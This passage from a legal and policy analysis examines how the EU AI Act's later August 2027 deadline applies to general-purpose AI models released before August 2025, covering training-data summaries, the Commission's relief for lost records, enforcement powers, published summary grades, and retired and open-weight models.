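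Disclosure would help more than a different test. The template for the summaries already has fields for a model's dependencies and the date it was placed on the market, which is why OpenAI stated that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are not modifications. But a provider that relies on the transition rule doesn't have to publish a summary until August 2027, so until then the public may not get this information for models that use the later deadline. A customer who wants documentation for a 2026 release can't easily find out whether the Act already entitles them to any.

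The Commission is better placed, since it can demand information from providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its enforcement powers to question leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. It could also ask about pre-training runs. Customers could get the same answer from a public list of the releases for which providers claim the 2027 deadline, and providers wouldn't have to reveal anything about how they trained the models.

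## What providers of older models must do by August 2027

By 2 August 2027, providers of older models must meet the duties that already apply to new models. How hard each duty is to meet depends mostly on whether it requires records of how the provider trained the model.

| Duty | What the provider can do without old records | What may need old records |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Describe the architecture and test the finished model | Design choices, training data, energy use |
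| Information for companies that build on the model | Test its capabilities and limits | Very little |
| Copyright policy | Set rules for future data collection | How the company treated opt-outs in the past |
| Training-data summary | Very little | Almost everything |
| EU representative | Appoint one | Nothing |
| Systemic-risk duties | Evaluate and secure the model, report incidents | The amount of training computation |

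Providers can estimate some missing figures. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that doesn't know how much energy the training took may estimate it from the computation used. If a company that has signed the Code of Practice doesn't know the computation either, it must document what is missing, and the AI Office will then make its own estimate.

The training-data summary is harder. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires only a rough total, such as "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, but more detail about sources. The provider must name every large public dataset and crawler it used, and state when the crawlers collected data. It must also list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content scraped. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.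 A company that kept its crawl data can produce this list with a script, but one that deleted the data after training may be unable to reconstruct it.

### What the Commission excuses

In Section 5.3 of the Guidelines, the European Commission states that providers of older models don't have to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" particular data, in these situations:

- where retraining or unlearning is impossible for something the provider has already done;
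- where the provider lacks some of the information about the training data;
- where finding that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must clearly disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its training-data summary.

The wording is a little odd because missing information has little to do with retraining. It is a reason to leave part of a form blank. It makes more sense that a provider needn't rebuild a model in 2027 because a crawler ignored publishers' opt-outs in 2022. The explanatory notice is clearer about the summary. If a provider cannot supply something "despite their best efforts", because the information is unavailable or retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, it must state and justify the gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template repeats this rule.

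According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, developers can "assert" that information is unavailable if they give reasons. The public will mostly have to take such claims on trust, because it can't check a company's archives. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and ask for corrections, but it won't go through the training data work by work.

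The relief expressly covers the copyright policy and the summary but not the technical documentation, so a provider with poor records has no express excuse for gaps there, apart from the rule on energy. The relief also applies only to the AI Act. A company that copied books unlawfully in 2021 can still lose a copyright case over them, whatever it discloses in its summary. The relief is also unlikely to excuse gaps about recent data, because a provider that trained an older model further in 2026 should know what data it used.

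The Act contains no such exemption, so a court could in principle disagree with the Commission. Such a disagreement seems unlikely to matter much for retraining, because Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to put a copyright policy in place, and this arguably never meant rebuilding models it had already finished.

### The safety duties

The relief helps little when an older model carries systemic risk, because the provider can still run adversarial tests on a 2024 model, secure the servers and report incidents as they happen without knowing which websites were in the training data. The only figure it needs from the original training is the amount of computation used, and the Commission accepts an estimate based on the hardware or the model's architecture.

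The two could overlap on unlearning. Suppose tests show that an older model gives real help with making a pathogen, and the surest remedy is to remove that knowledge from the weights. The provider might cite Section 5.3 and refuse. But the Commission wants these cases disclosed in the copyright policy and the summary, which suggests it was thinking about training data and copyright, not dangerous capabilities. The provider could also filter the model's answers, train it to refuse or restrict access to it. If none of that is enough, an exemption from unlearning is a weak argument for keeping the model on the market.

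The Commission has promised some patience over external evaluations, for new models as well as older ones, because the field is young and evaluators' methods may be inconsistent.

### What the Commission can do before the deadline

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from providers, evaluate their models, and order measures ranging from reducing a risk to recalling a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. Stan notes that a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request.

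It is less clear whether these powers already apply to older models. A fine for a missing summary would almost certainly fail, since the summary isn't due yet. But Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, as well as to check compliance. Investigating those risks doesn't require the provider to have breached anything, so the Commission could examine a dangerous older model now.

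The argument against is that Article 111(3) postpones "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", which could include the obligation to cooperate with an investigation. The Commission's FAQ seems to support this, since it says the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to older models. However, the Commission's Guidelines say that from August 2026 it will enforce "all obligations" against providers that are not fully compliant, and they do not repeat the exception for older models. Neither passage was written with this question in mind, so neither is strong evidence.

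Lawyers have published little that helps settle whether the Commission may investigate providers of older models before August 2027. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) calls Article 111(3) the "GPAI legacy clause" and, like Mishcon de Reya, gives the 2027 date for compliance, but that date doesn't answer the question. Slaughter and May, writing a month after enforcement began, doesn't discuss older models.

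The Commission's safest step is to ask a provider whether its model counts as an older one. If the provider could refuse to answer by claiming the later deadline, nobody could test that claim. An order to change or withdraw an older model before August 2027 would be much easier to challenge, and the Commission would probably want evidence of a serious risk before issuing one.

### Rules that already apply to products

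The extra time for older models doesn't extend to products built on them. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation and some kinds of social scoring, apply to AI systems of any age. Since August 2026, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company can breach them without intending that use if the system's design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the company has no reasonable safeguards. So a firm that runs an image app on a 2024 model needs those safeguards now, even though the model's provider doesn't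 yet have to tell it about the model's limits.

Customers can put pressure on model providers before the August 2027 deadline. The company behind a product must mark synthetic content, but Slaughter and May reports that such companies are asking model providers to support the marking tools.

### What disclosure looks like so far

The summaries for newer models are the best available guide to what providers will publish in 2027. In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future complained that GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series had all come out without a meaningful summary. OpenAI described GPT-5's training data in a single sentence about public information, material from partners and data from users or trainers. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice. Open Future suspected that they were delaying until enforcement began, each waiting for another to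 publish first. It also suggested that they were reluctant to show how similar their data was, since every large developer probably uses nearly all publicly available data.

The later rise in published summaries fits the buying-time theory. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported finding only five summaries by 12 January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three work, had found 39 by 7 August, five days after enforcement began, and 80 by December, including summaries for Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3. Companies also released more models over that period, so enforcement can't explain the whole increase.

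The quality of the summaries improved less. In August the lab graded 38 of the 39 summaries, giving most a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. It also counted 20 models with no summary, excluding those whose summaries are not due until 2027. In December, 46 of the 64 graded summaries had a C or C+ for transparency, and the number of missing summaries had risen to 46.

Under the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, assessors grade each summary on up to 242 questions, such as whether it names the crawlers, and weight each question from 1 to 25 by importance. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness score covers accessibility and comprehension. A grade of C, which the lab labels "marginal", requires at least 50% of the available points.

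The lab acknowledges that the weights are its own judgement. It also assumes that the information is correct unless the summary contradicts itself, so a good grade doesn't prove that a company told the truth about its data. But the faults the lab lists are easy to verify. By August, it had found no provider that listed the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Most providers that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, didn't name the version, so readers couldn't look up which pages it contained.

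These companies were filling in the template for models they had just trained, so they had far less excuse for omissions than providers of older models will have. If they leave out the domain list, a company that can cite lost records probably will too. The count of missing summaries is less informative because it depends on the lab's preliminary view of which models need one, and that view may be too strict in places. For example, the December list includes Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released three days after the cut-off. If it shares a training run with Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, its summary isn't due until August 2027.

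### Older models that already have a summary

Some providers have already published their summaries. Microsoft released Phi-4, a small open model, in December 2024. The AI Accountability Lab's *Phi-4* (2026) dates the model's summary to November 2025, 20 months before the deadline. The summary is the worst the lab has graded, with a D for transparency and the only F for usefulness.

The model's age doesn't explain the grade very well. Microsoft's (2025) summary for Phi-4 describes the training data as an extension of the data for an earlier model, Phi-3, and puts the amount of text at between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens, a range the template allows. The weaker parts have little to do with lost records. Under the official template's heading on rightsholders' opt-outs, companies are supposed to describe what they did to respect them. In an archived version of the summary, Microsoft instead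 addresses whether the dataset includes copyrighted material, and answers that it follows all required laws.

Phi-2 is a year older, but Microsoft (2025) could still name its main sources of training data, which were synthetic data from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and filtered web pages from the public dataset Falcon RefinedWeb. Microsoft may not have to publish a summary for Phi-2. The model has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the Commission's rule of thumb of 10^23.

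Two other developers did much better with models from before the cut-off. Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, from July 2025, has a B+ in both categories. Pleias 1.0, which a French start-up released in December 2024, has an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Both companies emphasise working with open data, so they had less reason to withhold information and probably kept better records. Large commercial developers may find the task harder, but these cases weaken the claim that a good summary can't be written afterwards.

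### Retired models and open weights

There is no official count of the older models that will still be on the market in August 2027. Many of the leading closed models will be gone by then. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, after about a year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to developers, so it remained on the market.

**If a provider withdraws a model before the deadline**, its duties still fall due on a literal reading of Article 111(3). The article covers providers of models that "have been placed on the market", and a later withdrawal doesn't undo that. But several of the duties would then serve little purpose, such as providing instructions for customers who can no longer use the model. Section 5.3 of the Guidelines doesn't deal with withdrawal, and the Commission seems unlikely to spend much effort on models that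 nobody can buy.

The summary is the exception, because rightsholders may still want to know what a company trained on. Newer models can also be trained on data that a retired model generated. The template calls for providers to name the models that generated their synthetic data and link to those models' summaries "where available". If the older model never gets a summary, there is nothing to link to, and part of the newer model's training history stays hidden.

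A provider that retires a 2025 release has not withdrawn the model if a 2026 release from the same training run is still on the market, because the two releases count as one model.

**Open weights are harder to withdraw.** The provider can delete its download page, but other people will have copies, and some will host them or build on them. The Act's duties stay with the provider. For a small model under a truly open licence, those duties are only the copyright policy and the summary, which the provider can publish on its own website without controlling the copies. If the company no longer exists, there may be nobody left to write these documents.

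The most difficult case is an older open model with systemic risk. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, so the model is well above the systemic-risk threshold. Meta can still test the model and report incidents. But it can't add safeguards to copies that other people run, and there is little point in guarding weights against theft after publishing them. A recall order wouldn't remove those copies either. For such a model, assessing the risks may be more useful than anything Meta could still do to reduce them.

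### The rightsholders' complaint

Rightsholders have good reason to dislike the delay. Nearly every copyright case about AI training that began before August 2025 concerns an older model, so the models whose data they most want to know about are the last to need a summary. Even then, providers may leave gaps in the summaries. The lab found in August that none of the newer summaries mentioned the data sources then at issue in lawsuits.

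On the other hand, a company can't disclose information it no longer has, and a strict rule would push it to withdraw the model or guess. An earlier deadline might also have helped rightsholders less than they hope. Even a complete summary lists only the largest domains and datasets, so a novelist or the owner of a small website would often learn nothing definite about their own work. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about particular domains on request, but this is voluntary.

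The case for excusing lost records is fairly strong, but it doesn't justify giving companies two years to disclose facts they have on file. Another drawback is that a company that deletes its records before August 2027 will have less to disclose. The AI Office could address this by asking when the information was lost. A provider that threw away its crawl logs in 2023 has a reasonable excuse, but one that did so after July 2025, when the template was already public, could hardly claim to have made its best efforts.
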